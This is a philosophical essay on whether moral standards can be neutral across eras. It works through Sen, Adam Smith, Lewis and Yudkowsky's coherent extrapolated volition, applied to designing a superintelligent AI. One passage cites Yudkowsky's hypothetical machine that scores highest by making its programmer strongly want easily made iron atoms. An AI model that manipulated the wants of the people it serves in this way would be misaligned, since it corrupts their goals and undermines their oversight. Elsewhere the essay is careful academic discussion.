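If everyone with a certain upbringing has the same blind spot, one remedy is to consult people with a different upbringing. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew this remedy from Smith in "Open and Closed Impartiality" (2002) and *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He calls the people whose arrangements are being judged the focal group. Impartiality is *closed* if only members of that group do the judging, and *open* if the judges also consider how things look to outsiders.

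Sen's main example of closed impartiality is John Rawls's original position, in which imagined citizens choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. A citizen who does not know whether he will be rich or poor has no reason to favour the rich. But if all the citizens believe that murderers deserve to die, not knowing their own places gives them no reason to question whether anyone does. Sen calls this weakness *procedural parochialism*: the procedure removes the members' bias toward their own interests but not their shared prejudices. He treats it separately from the problem of groups whose membership depends on the decision itself. *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (Elmore 2025) defends Rawls, arguing that his theory has plenty of room for open impartiality.

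Sen recommends scrutiny from a distance for practices as different as the stoning of adulterous women under the Taliban and capital punishment in the United States. Outsiders contribute by raising doubts and offering arguments that insiders had not considered, so the method does not assume that outsiders are wiser than insiders. Outsiders have their own customs, but these are less likely to be exactly the same as the insiders' customs.

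Bréban and Gilardone (2020), in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account*, point out that Sen's spectators are not quite Smith's. Smith's spectator is an imagined figure whom an individual consults about his own conduct, while Sen's are real observers who take part in public discussion and resemble what Smith calls the "man without". Bréban and Gilardone do not regard this as a serious fault, because Sen set out to extend Smith's idea rather than to interpret it. The difference is easy to ignore when the outsiders live abroad, since we can ask them what they think, but it becomes important when they live in another century and we cannot ask them.

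### Consulting other centuries

Smith was already scrutinizing a custom across time when he condemned exposure, since he read about it some two thousand years later and had no part in it. We can also try to see our own practices as the Greeks might have seen them, but we have to rely on what they wrote. Most of the surviving texts come from educated free men, with few from slaves and none from the infants who were exposed. To find out what Aristotle would think of a practice that did not exist in his time, we have to extend what he said about other things, and we may end up attributing our own opinions to him. Hume, similarly, decides for himself how his Athenian audience reacts to the French.

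Even so, texts limit how readers can interpret them. An admirer of Aristotle cannot read him as condemning the exposure of infants. An argument is also no weaker because its author is dead, so an ancient Greek objection to something we do deserves as much attention as the same objection from a living foreigner.

Future people have left no texts, so we can't consult them directly, as we can Sen's real observers. We have to use Smith's imagined spectator instead, whom we build from people we know or have read about.

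This prevents open impartiality from giving a neutral result. Suppose that people at each date consult their own era and every earlier one whose writings survive. Americans in 1800 can consult Athens. People today can consult Athens and 1800, and our descendants will be able to consult all three. Each era can consult more people than the one before, but none can consult its successors. If our descendants would raise a decisive objection to some future, people today could follow Sen's method perfectly and still approve of that future, while later people using the same method would reject it.

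Distance in time also weakens the outsiders' influence. Bréban and Gilardone argue that Smith's account of sympathy explains, as Sen does not, how real onlookers can lead people to revise their beliefs without coercion or self-interest. Presumably this happens partly because we are uncomfortable when an onlooker cannot share our feelings. The dead and the unborn are not there to make us uncomfortable, so we would have to rely on the wish to deserve approval from people we will never meet.

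*On the Practical Impossibility of Being Both Well-Informed and Impartial* (Sivertsen 2019) identifies a further difficulty with imagining distant lives. It begins from Fonna Forman-Barzilai's objection, in her book *Adam Smith and the Circles of Sympathy* (2010), that the spectator has to be close and distant at once. Our friends know us well but are partial, and strangers are impartial but know little about us. Sivertsen argues that learning about a stranger without meeting him would not avoid the problem, and bases this on construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. On this theory, we think in detail about things that feel near and in general terms about things that feel far away, and thinking about something in detail also makes it feel nearer. Booking the tickets for next summer's holiday, for example, can make next summer seem closer. Time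 is one of the theory's four kinds of distance, along with physical distance, social distance and how hypothetical something is. If Sivertsen is right, imagining a life in the year 10,000 in enough detail to judge it would make us less impartial about it.

He is discussing what actual people can do. A theorist could still define right conduct by what an informed and impartial spectator would feel, whether or not anyone can take up that position. But Smith's theory would then lose its main practical advantage over Firth's. The partiality might also sometimes help. A reader who at first found some future society repellent might judge it more fairly after coming to feel close to one of its members.

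### Whether the spectator can outgrow his upbringing

Forman-Barzilai's more general doubt is about culture. Her earlier article, *Sympathy in Space(s)* (2005), distinguishes physical, affective, and historical or cultural spaces in which sympathy operates. In a review of her book, *Adam Smith and the circles of sympathy* (2012), Sam Fleischacker praises her explanation of why the spectator corrects affective bias far better than historical or cultural bias. Someone who favours his brother can find many people who don't, and can use their reactions to imagine an impartial spectator. If everybody he has ever met approves of slavery, he has far less to help him imagine a spectator without that bias.

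Forman-Barzilai thinks one part of Smith's morality escapes this problem. Smith bases the rules of justice on our revulsion at cruelty, and she thinks this revulsion works largely outside sympathy and so doesn't depend on local custom. Fleischacker agrees that instinctive horror is enough to condemn massacre, but he doubts that it can support much more. Justice also covers property, contracts, punishment and taxation, and we cannot define most injustices of these kinds without referring to social norms. He adds that slavery without its usual brutality might not strike everyone as obviously cruel.

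A passage in Part V makes even the narrower claim uncertain. Smith repeats second-hand reports that some North American peoples tortured prisoners of war over slow fires while onlookers smoked tobacco and amused themselves as if nothing were happening. The reports may be exaggerated or false, but Smith evidently believed that training in hardship could leave people unmoved by extreme cruelty in front of them.

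*The impartiality of Smith's spectator* (2018) also rejects Sen's reading, arguing that the spectator is a product of socialization and serves to pass on conventional norms. As a remedy, the paper proposes amending Smith's account so that a person deliberately learns the moral outlooks of other societies and draws on them when judging the conventions of his own.

Ben-Moshe thinks Smith's theory already contains what it needs. He describes two stages, starting with a *societal* spectator who corrects for ignorance and self-interest but may keep the biases of his society. A *universal* spectator then removes any arbitrary limit on whose interests and perspectives count. Among slaveholders, the societal spectator may take "all concerned" to mean only the slaveholders concerned, whereas the universal spectator includes everyone the action affects. In support, Ben-Moshe cites Smith's description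 of the spectator as "merely a man in general" and the representative of mankind, from a passage that Smith added in the second edition and replaced in the sixth.

This is a real improvement, because a spectator who considers the slave's interests at all has gone beyond many Athenians, but it does not settle how much weight he should give them. A man in general must either have been brought up somewhere or have only the dispositions that all human beings share, and the same two alternatives caused problems for Firth's normal observer. Ben-Moshe also appeals to Smith's claim that custom cannot greatly distort a society's general style of conduct, and suggests that general norms against slavery and genocide constrain local ones. But Smith immediately contrasts the general style with particular usages, which custom can distort very badly, and slavery seems to be one of these.

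Smith's own writing is perhaps better evidence that a spectator can criticize his society. While Britain's slave trade was still legal, he wrote that fortune had never been crueller to mankind than when it subjected African "nations of heroes" to the refuse of Europe's jails. He admired the Africans for their contempt of pain and death, a virtue he thought comfortable societies like his own neglected. So he judged a European practice partly by a standard he associated with other peoples. The passage is not a complete case against slavery, since part of his complaint is that the masters were worse men than the slaves. But it fits the argument in *Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism* (Richardson, 2021) that conscience can overcome local prejudice because the socialization that forms it includes contact with outsiders. Smith's contact was indirect, through the reports of Europeans who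 had met the people he described.

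## Extrapolated volition and the test of the ancient Greeks

Smith's spectator starts from the feelings of the people around him and has trouble getting beyond them. Extrapolated volition also starts from actual people, but its standard is what they would want after they had learned and grown a great deal. If the ancient Greeks could have applied this standard to themselves without ruining things for later ages, it would have a fair claim to belong to no generation.

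### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes and wants the diamond that is in one of them. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to ask for box A, but his *volition* is to have box B.

He gives four reasons why handing over box A would not really help Fred. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would later wish he had chosen box B, but would not have regretted choosing box B. He wanted box A only because he thought it held the diamond. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. All four reasons apply here, but some can apply without the others. If someone drugged Fred so that an empty box delighted him, he would feel no disappointment or regret, but he would still have asked for box B if he had known. Extrapolated volition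 mostly develops the fourth reason, which concerns what Fred would have chosen if he had known more.

Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and we want to know how he would want us to design a very powerful artificial intelligence. To tell us, he would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. His answers might depend on how those years went, and the present Fred might not recognize the man who gave them. Some of his present wishes still apply. He doesn't know what a paperclip is, but he wouldn't want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

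Yudkowsky uses three measures to describe how far an extrapolation has gone and how much we can rely on it.

*Spread* is how unpredictable a volition is. If there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can predict this more precisely, your volition about the banana has spread.

*Muddle* is self-contradiction. Someone who won't want a banana if he gets one, and will complain if he doesn't, has a muddled volition.

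*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as he is now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, he would readily agree. At a medium distance, he would need a long education before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.

Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance and has almost no spread or muddle. It would be muddled if he refused to discuss whether the diamond might be in box B but would still be indignant to find box A empty. Extrapolation would presumably turn an Athenian slaveholder against slavery only at medium distance or further, if at all. Yudkowsky thinks people dealing with their friends should keep to short distances, because we extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering for other people's own good. But judging across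 eras requires the longer distances, where extrapolation is least reliable.

### From one mind to humankind

The full procedure begins with a model of each living person's mind. A reader asked Yudkowsky whether he meant to collect the values of past and present humans and extend the trends. He replied that he meant to model individual minds in enough detail to estimate how each would respond to certain improvements. Ideally, the estimate would match how a person's opinions would change if she gained new knowledge, thought for a year, or grew up for another fifty years. The choice between modeling minds and extending trends matters for value drift, because extending a trend would continue any change in values, even one caused only by one group having more children than another.

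The model then changes in several ways, which Yudkowsky takes in order.

First, the person *knows more*, as Fred does when he learns where the diamond is.

Next, she *thinks faster*, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find, after another week's thought, that three ropes and a teddy bear would be enough.

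She also becomes *more the person she wished she were*. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder a man named Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalization for his hatred of Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If we extrapolate that hope and reduce the hatred, he is horrified at what he had planned, so Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder. This result depends on what Fred already believes about hatred. A man raised to admire revenge might wish he could hate more steadily, and the same step would then strengthen his desire to kill.

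Instructing the procedure to make people wiser would require a definition of wisdom. Yudkowsky's solution is to develop the definition in rounds. We ask what a person would mean by wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, make her wiser by that definition, and repeat this until her answer stops changing.

In the extrapolation, people also *grow up farther together*. Most of us form our opinions in company, so the procedure has to model how people would influence one another, rather than what each would become alone. It may leave out influences that people would not want it to include, such as television that is appealing but worthless.

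Finally, the procedure keeps what *coheres*. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so this is not a simple majority vote. He gives no formula, but if we multiplied numbers by strength in a group of a hundred, sixty people with a preference of strength 1 would score 60, and ten with an opposing preference of strength 7 would score 70. Where volitions don't cohere, the procedure leaves the matter open. Arbital gives the example of people who all want to avoid being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity might turn out not to want anything coherent, and thinks a procedure that forced an answer would be answering a different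 question.

People's views about extrapolation count too. The procedure leaves out desires that they would not want it to include, and it can replace itself if they would prefer another procedure. Yudkowsky therefore calls it an *initial dynamic*, a starting process for finding out what people want.

Yudkowsky predicted that "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" would stay current until late June 2004, but two days later he had an insight that made him call parts of it obsolete. He decided that he had confused the initial dynamic with a description of a good society to follow it. He thought the rules about coherence and influence, including the rule that agreement should be easier to block than to create, belonged mainly to the description of the society. If the initial dynamic required compromise about everything, people would have to compromise even about whether to stop compromising. He had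 already described spread, muddle and distance as ad hoc, and he said that he might scrap the whole proposal in 2005. He didn't withdraw the steps for improving each mind, and Arbital's later account keeps most of them as three directions of change: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge with some added self-control.

### What the Greeks should have done

The mathematician Archimedes of Syracuse lived in the third century BC, when most Greeks accepted slavery. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine him building a superintelligent machine. They ask what strategy we would want him to follow if we couldn't tell him specifically what he was doing wrong. They think people today are in much the same position relative to the future.

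Archimedes could have given the machine a fixed version of Greek morality, but that would have preserved slavery. He could have let its values change at random, but as Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out, most random changes in ethics would be folly or gibberish. Arbital's article describes problems with other instructions. "Do what is right" doesn't specify a question that the machine can compute. "Do what people will approve of in a thousand years" fails because the machine would influence what those people approved of. Even without its influence, they might have tampered with their own brains and accidentally left themselves in permanent bliss. To tell the machine to pursue modern values, the Greeks would have needed to know what those were.

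The ancient Greeks could have specified valid directions of change without specifying a destination. Arbital's three directions are examples. Suppose an Athenian supports slavery because he thinks that slaves cannot run their own lives. He only has to accept that his moral opinions should change if they rest on a factual mistake, and the machine can then find the mistake for him. He doesn't have to suspect that his belief about slaves is false, or that he might stop supporting slavery without it.

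The main reason to consider extrapolated volition a candidate for neutrality is that its instructions mention neither glorious death nor liberal democracy, and people of any period who think they might be wrong could have a reason to adopt them.

However, the test of the ancient Greeks is not neutral. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want a strategy whose outcome "would still be acceptable", and the people who must accept it are modern. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* also relies on modern judgment when it asks readers to imagine the Romans locking in their morals two thousand years ago and assumes that moral progress is real. An ancient Roman could object that a method passes this test by leading away from his values and towards ours. Passing would then show that the method can escape an ancient outlook, but not that it can escape a modern one.

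Part of the argument still holds despite this objection. Anyone who thinks some of his moral opinions may be wrong has a reason not to make all of them permanent, whether or not later generations would know better. An ancient Greek could accept this without agreeing that we are morally better than he is.

### A telephone to Archimedes

*Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007) explores what it would mean to give Archimedes a method without its modern results. The chronophone is an imaginary telephone to Archimedes that transmits the way of thinking behind a caller's words instead of the words themselves. If a modern caller recommends votes for women because her culture approves of them, Archimedes hears advice that his own culture would approve of, which is to install a virtuous tyrant like Hiero II, whose rule brought Syracuse fifty years of peace.

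Clever arguments don't help the caller. She might build a careful case for equality before the law from premises that Archimedes would accept, but she would be looking for arguments that lead a neutral listener to a conclusion she already holds. If Archimedes did the same, he would produce a careful case for the privileges of wealthy male landowners. It also makes no difference whether the conclusion is true, so "the Earth circles the Sun" comes out as "the Sun circles the Earth".

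In the earlier notation, the chronophone transmits something like E and lets Archimedes supply his own v(t). Most people who want to improve the past would rather send him the modern result. The essay illustrates the difference with slavery. At some point, somebody who accepted slavery must have turned against it without setting out to be persuaded. Arguments that abolitionists invented later cannot explain how that person changed his mind.

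The essay suggests that genuine doubt would get through to Archimedes. If a caller had seriously wondered whether the scientific method was flawed and described her doubts, Archimedes would hear doubts about deferring to authority. If she had only pretended to doubt, he would hear questions designed to lead him back to deference.

Recommending the scientific method to Archimedes does not work, because it is what educated people now believe about knowledge. The advice reaches him as a passage from Plato's *Republic* in which only the study of real being and the unseen raises the soul. This is awkward for extrapolated volition, because "learn more facts" is also ordinary modern advice and might reach Archimedes as advice to look away from the physical world. A Greek who doubted his own morals as seriously as Yudkowsky doubts his might therefore look for a procedure that corrects unknown errors,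 yet choose different improvements.

It is also unclear how abstractly the chronophone should describe a way of thinking. One reader proposed praising space exploration, hoping that Archimedes would hear an argument for exploring by sea. Another pointed out that the device might use a more general description, such as "continue what has brought your culture success", which for the Greeks could mean philosophy. Both descriptions fit the same modern speech, but Archimedes would hear different advice depending on which one the device used. Before we can say that the Greeks could have used our method, we have to decide how much of our thinking is part of the method and how much comes from our circumstances.

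### Advice between enemies

The Greeks test uses a modern judge, but another of Yudkowsky's arguments uses two judges who distrust each other. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are technically brilliant, sincerely devoted to their cause, and afraid of making a mistake that would ruin the future of Islam. One asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligent machine. Another suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and carry out what he finds there, but they realize he would never take this advice. They need advice general enough to correct serious errors, and one way to persuade him would be to show that he would want them to follow the same advice.

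Yudkowsky also runs this exercise in reverse, asking what he would tell the terrorists and then following that advice himself. He thinks they would tell him not to trust his present opinions, and to extrapolate an Eliezer who knew more and thought faster. They would prefer an extrapolation base of only Muslims, but since he would refuse, they would tell him to include the whole world. Because only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would also want him to extrapolate to medium distance, which they think is far enough for everyone to see the truth of Islam. Neither side knows what to say about long distances, so both leave that question to their medium-distance volitions.

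The rule behind this exchange is that nobody may mention himself. In Yudkowsky's example, Dennis breaks the rule because he believes that fairness requires him to own the world. Dennis has an obvious reason to like this principle, but nobody else has a reason to adopt it. A method passes this test only if people with opposed values would each want the other to use it.

This is a better argument for neutrality than the Greeks test, since it doesn't assume that either side's values are more advanced. But each side may accept the method because it expects to win. The terrorists expect extrapolated humanity to become Muslim, and Yudkowsky advises leaving them with that hope so that they won't be tempted to interfere. Arbital's article similarly concedes that agreeing on a method is easier before anyone has seen what it produces. If the Greeks ran the procedure, they might be horrified to find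 no glorious deaths in the result. They would then have to decide whether they had agreed to the method or only to the result they expected.

The argument also applies only to people who share a certain caution. Yudkowsky sets aside everyone who merely wants power or has never feared being wrong. He says he doesn't know whether the remaining groups would still have anything to fight over.

We can apply the same reasoning to opponents from different eras. A Greek who feared our errors would want us to include Greeks in the extrapolation base, and we would want him to include us. Neither could ask the other to include only the asker's era, so the reasoning seems to support the obvious compromise of including every era. Yudkowsky's proposal, however, includes only people who are alive, a restriction that Arbital defends mainly on grounds of fairness and practical politics.

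### The same method or the same answer

Extrapolated volition has something like neutral wording if the ancient Greeks could have used the same method as us. Its result is neutral only if they would also have reached the same verdicts, which is a separate claim that is easy to confuse with the first.

A simple calculation shows how much these claims can differ. The rule is to divide 4 by a number, average the result with that number, and repeat with the average. Starting from 1 gives 2.5, then 2.05, then about 2.0006, and the numbers settle at 2. Starting from 5 also leads to 2, but starting from −1 gives −2.5, then −2.05, and the numbers settle at −2. All three calculations follow the rule correctly, and another round changes nothing at either 2 or −2. Someone who had tried only positive numbers might easily conclude that the starting point made no difference.

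Yudkowsky similarly says that different reasonable ways of starting the extrapolation might lead to different stable definitions of volition, which he calls attractors, or might all end in essentially the same place. He is discussing the programmers' choice of procedure, but people's starting values could have the same effect. If several end points are each best by their own criteria, he is content with any of them that gives people a good place to live. His procedure would also find a moral argument so clear that any open-minded human would have to accept it, if there were one, but he doesn't expect that there is.

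Yudkowsky (2001) had earlier described a more ambitious ideal in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, where he said that a truly perfect machine would act rightly even if all of its programmers were wrong about what right action was. He illustrated one kind of disagreement with a planet where Dexters want everyone to drive on the right and Sinisters want everyone to drive on the left. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a fact about accidents would settle their dispute. But he was describing perfection before considering any compromises, and some moral disagreements, such as the one between the lovers of glory and the lovers of peace, are not only about facts.

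Arbital's article compares moral disagreement to a dispute between two scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept a figure in between, but both could agree to let a machine assess the evidence by sound methods. We expect this to produce a single answer because the electron has the same mass whoever measures it. But extrapolation starts from each person's own values, so an ancient Greek and a modern person may be measuring different things. The article acknowledges that people probably do not all share the same implicit moral questions.

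Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* goes further and identifies what is right with the result of extrapolating a particular person at a particular moment. This is partly to avoid the conclusion that a pill that makes you want to murder children would make it right to murder them. Since "right" refers to the extrapolation of the person you actually are, the pill only changes what you do. But the theory doesn't guarantee that an ancient Greek's extrapolation would match ours, and if the two differed, he and we would mean different things by "right".

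The texts therefore support the claim that the Greeks could have used the same method, subject to the chronophone's difficulty about what the method includes, but not the claim that they would have got the same answer. Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes depend on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. The wishes of people who love everyone can support each other, while the wishes of people who hate each other's groups cancel out. These are reasons to hope that values converge, but showing that they do would require separate evidence.

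In the ancient Greeks test, Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask only that a machine built by Archimedes recognize "at least some of" our ethics as progress. Extrapolated Greeks might abolish slavery and give women the vote but keep contests in which volunteers fight to the death. Many people today would dislike these contests without thinking that the Greeks had ruined the future. The method might therefore pass the test without producing a neutral result, since Greek and modern extrapolations would disagree about the contests.

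### A human from no particular time

If the result depends on where we start, we might start from no particular people. Yudkowsky considers this only as a fallback, in case extrapolating real people produced something terrible, perhaps because most of them turned out not to care about others. The programmers could switch the machine off, though they would have no right to adjust its results. They could then extrapolate an "idealized generic human", possibly with an initial push towards altruism. They could also start with an imaginary civilization of genetically diverse people from "the 99% niceness bracket", which presumably means the nicest one per cent.

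Neither of these starting points is a population from any actual date, but each has a psychology that something has to determine.

If the programmers derived the generic human from the most obvious source, the average of the real minds they could study, it would have mostly contemporary opinions.

Human genes look more promising, because they have changed much less than customs since Archimedes' time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that all humans share a common brain architecture, which might give Greek and modern programmers nearly the same starting point. But genes produce an infant, and Yudkowsky doubts that we could safely extrapolate an infant's volition. A six-month-old does not wish to become an adult human, so extrapolating its volition might turn it into something very strange. We expect infants to become people like us partly because parents bring them up that way. A generic human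 therefore needs an upbringing too, and somebody has to choose it, as with Firth's normal observer.

The members of an imaginary civilization would at least have others to grow up with. But its first generation would still need customs, and the same genes are compatible with many sets of customs.

The push towards altruism raises the same problem as the benevolence of Campbell's observer. Elsewhere in his essay, Yudkowsky objects to biasing the procedure towards compassion and away from hatred, asking how the programmers decided that compassion was better. He also says that programmers who wrote their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into the search for leaders would be taking over the world by proxy. Choosing the nicest one per cent for an imaginary civilization seems open to the same objection.

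He does limit the programmers to perhaps three tries, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, because choosing one of three options conveys log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information. Sixteen tries would amount to 4 bits, and he thinks programmers who needed that many should rethink their whole strategy. But this counts only the choice among the candidates, not the decisions made in designing each one. A Greek programmer could stay within three tries and still fill his imaginary civilization with people who were generous to their friends, brave in battle and kind to their slaves.

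## Whose responses count, and at what date

A definition can refer to real people only as "we" instead of inventing a human from no particular time. For example, it might say that a good future is one we would approve of on reflection. This wording names no era, but "we" refers to different people depending on who says it, so the standard can still depend on the speaker's era.

### Lewis and the word "we"

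In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, the philosopher David Lewis (1999) defines a value as anything of the right category that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then has to say what valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, how necessary the link between values and dispositions is, and who "we" are.

As Marques (2019) explains in *Hybrid Dispositionalism and the Law*, Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't does not value smoking in this sense. Conditions are ideal when a person has full imaginative acquaintance with a thing, which means she imagines it as vividly and thoroughly as possible. In the earlier notation, this acquaintance is the idealization E, and "we" are the people who supply v(t).

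In a passage Marques quotes, Lewis answers the question about "we" by falling back on narrower and narrower groups. When Lewis calls something a value, he means that all mankind are disposed to value it, "or anyway all nowadays are", or everyone alive except a few eccentrics on remote islands, or he and his listener, or at least he himself. He describes his claim as "relative if need be, but absolute otherwise".

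If mankind as a whole does not agree, Lewis first narrows the group whose responses count to everyone alive now. An ancient Athenian who followed the same rule would count his own contemporaries and exclude us. So a claim about value is independent of any era only where all eras agree.

Lewis openly acknowledges how much his theory depends on us, and he does not seek a timeless standard. He says the theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but that it comes "too close for comfort". Nolan (2021) reports in *What Would Lewis Do?* that Lewis called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles".

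Marques also discusses the philosopher Andy Egan's objection to Lewis's theory. If "we" means everybody, there may be no values at all, and if it means some smaller group, people from different groups will be talking about different things. Firth's theory faced the same choice when ideal observers disagreed. Marques accepts that people from different groups may refer to different values, but replies that they also express attitudes, which can conflict even if their literal claims do not.

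This seems right about two people arguing over dinner, who will have to put up with each other's attitudes afterwards. According to Marques, talk about values also serves to help people build relationships. But a modern critic of slavery can't build a relationship with an Athenian who died in the fourth century BC. Their attitudes still conflict, but that gives us no reason to prefer either one.

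### A pill that makes everyone approve of murder

Suppose a town measures cloth by the length of its mayor's forearm. If the rule refers to whoever is mayor at the time, the same bolt of cloth measures more forearms after the town elects a mayor with shorter arms. If the rule refers to the man who was mayor when the town adopted it, the measurement never changes, but the unit is always that one man's forearm.

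We can understand "what we would approve of" in the same two ways. On the *rigid* reading, it always refers to the dispositions of the people now speaking, even when they are judging another time. On the *non-rigid* reading, it refers to the dispositions of whoever is there to judge at the time in question.

Now extend the earlier case of the murder pill from one person to everyone, by putting the drug in the world's water supply. If the drug worked by giving people false beliefs, such as that the victims come back to life, idealization would remove its effect. So suppose instead that it changes what people care about most basically, and that no amount of information or reflection changes them back. The readings then give these verdicts:

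| Who is speaking | Reading | Murders before the pill | Murders after the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone before the pill | Rigid | Wrong | Wrong |
| Someone after the pill | Rigid | Right | Right |
| Someone before the pill | Non-rigid | Wrong | Right |
| Someone after the pill | Non-rigid | Wrong | Right |

The rigid reading holds each speaker's standard constant, so a person who hasn't taken the pill can say that the pill would not make murder right, which is the answer most of us want. But a person who has taken it can use the same reading to say that murder was always right, even when everyone alive at the time condemned it. The reading gives no reason to prefer one speaker's standard to the other's, and we side with the first speaker because we haven't taken the pill.

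On the non-rigid reading, both speakers agree about every murder, but only because the responses of each period determine the verdict on that period's conduct. This agreement is not neutral, because the verdict on some of the same murders would have been different if the pill had come earlier. Slow value drift could have the same effect as the pill.

On the non-rigid reading, we could also improve the future by lowering our standards. Yudkowsky describes such a case in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (Read the Sequences). He imagines a machine instructed to do what its programmer wants. It scores 20 for making twenty units of something the programmer wants weakly, and 60 for thirty units of something he wants strongly. If the first thing is hard to make, the machine does best by making the programmer strongly want something easy to make, such as iron atoms, and then producing a great many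 of them.

### Rightness as a constant

Yudkowsky's own account of rightness is meant to avoid this. He compares two calculators. One calculates 2 + 3 and is wrong if it displays anything but 5. The other calculates what it will display when someone presses those keys, so any answer it gives is correct. He thinks people are like the first calculator. When we wonder what we should do, we are asking something like how to save people from harm or how everyone could have more fun, not what we will decide. The question also includes about a thousand other things, most of which we couldn't list.

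The philosopher Toby Ord suggested summarizing Yudkowsky's view as "I should do this" means "I would attempt this if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky rejects this summary because it makes morality a question about the speaker's own behaviour. Arbital identifies rightness with a particular person's extrapolated volition at a particular time. It calls this a logical constant, meaning that it would not change if that person's brain did.

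A sum on a blackboard works similarly. If someone rubs out 2 + 3 and writes 2 + 4, the answer to the sum on the board is now 6, but the answer to the original sum is still 5. The murder pill likewise gives people a new question to ask without changing the answer to the old one.

Some philosophers have likened Yudkowsky's view to rigid designation, in which a word refers to the same thing in every possible situation. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky says he doesn't see it that way. He compares the connection between fairness and equal division to the axioms of arithmetic, which identify numbers as the subject of a conversation. For judging across eras, though, his view has much the same consequence as the rigid reading, since an Athenian may have been asking a different moral question from ours. Yudkowsky allows that moral arguments can change a person's deepest values, and even their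 idea of what counts as a moral argument, but he says that "it all grows out of a particular starting point".

A defender of the rigid reading might add that she already disapproves of the person the pill would make her. Michael Smith (1989) considers this kind of defence in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, from the same symposium as Lewis's paper. He imagines caring about justice and disliking the selfish person he is in some other possible world. He says the dislike is no less arbitrary for that, since the selfish version of him dislikes the just one in return.

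Smith contrasts this with his dislike of people who constantly grin, which he would readily give up if someone offered him a method and a motive. He thinks we can't regard our concern for justice in that way, because disapproving of people who lack it means thinking that they have made a mistake. He proposes that reason itself requires moral concern, which would mean that the selfish version of him is reasoning badly. He accepts that if reason doesn't require it, all judgments about what is right are, strictly speaking, false.

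Smith's point about possible worlds applies at least as well to different eras, whose people can actually condemn one another. We condemn the Athenians for keeping slaves, and they might have condemned us for our softness. Making either condemnation rigid does not show that the other side is mistaken.

### Yudkowsky's case for including only the living

If every choice of "we" favours somebody, we could try to include everybody. Membership would then be neutral, unlike in Yudkowsky's proposal, which extrapolates only the values of living people.

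In 2004 Yudkowsky granted that the trillions or more who might live later could seem to outweigh the six billion then alive. He replied that those six billion "carry the seed complexity", apparently meaning that later values would have to grow out of theirs. He also left open to revision whose values are extrapolated, so the extrapolated majority could, for example, admit chimpanzees in the next round.

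Arbital argues against including all mammals in the base from the start. If including them is a good idea, extrapolated humans will decide to do it anyway, and if it is a bad one, building it in could make the mistake permanent. Extrapolated animals might also want terrible things, such as to become god-emperors and rule over other animals that suffer. The same arguments apply to including all thinking beings in the universe, whose extrapolated wishes might be as alien to us as those of a parasitic wasp.

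The article admits that these arguments would also justify excluding most people. If we should leave animals out because extrapolated humans can decide to include them, the people building the machine could leave out the rest of humanity for the same reason. The article therefore relies mainly on a political argument. Living people can support the project, oppose it, or start a fight over who controls it. Counting each of them equally is a Schelling point, an arrangement that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out.

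Leaving out the dead is harder to justify than leaving out animals, because some of the dead contributed to the project's ideas and their extrapolated wishes would probably be much less alien. But Arbital says that the physicist Leo Szilard, for example, cannot complain about being left out, and that the living can include him later if they think it fair.

This may be a good reason for someone trying to prevent a war over a machine, but it doesn't justify leaving Szilard out of a standard for judging the far future, since whether he can make trouble for us has no bearing on whether his values are worse than ours. The problem is clear in the case of living people who have no political power. Arbital includes young children and tribes who have never heard of artificial intelligence, partly because they will live in the future that the machine creates, but future generations will live in it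 too, and for longer.

The promise that the living can admit others later also offers limited reassurance. An assembly of Athenian citizens could have made the same promise to slaves. Perhaps extrapolated citizens would have kept it, but the slaves' admission would have depended on the values of the people who had excluded them.

Arbital considers what should happen if the extrapolated wishes of living people turn out to be bad, for example if 90 per cent of extrapolated humanity would choose a world in which people could own artificial thinking beings as slaves. The article suggests extrapolating the project's contributors separately and letting them accept or reject the result, but not amend it. If they reject it, the machine extrapolates everyone again but discards the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare. The contributors then vote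 again, and the machine shuts down if they reject the second result.

This helps only if the contributors are better than the majority, and it gives a few people from one period a veto. In 2004 Yudkowsky asked whether a similar check should give the past a veto over the future. He thought any sufficiently distant future, however good, was guaranteed to have something about it that would horrify us.

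### Christiano's other candidates

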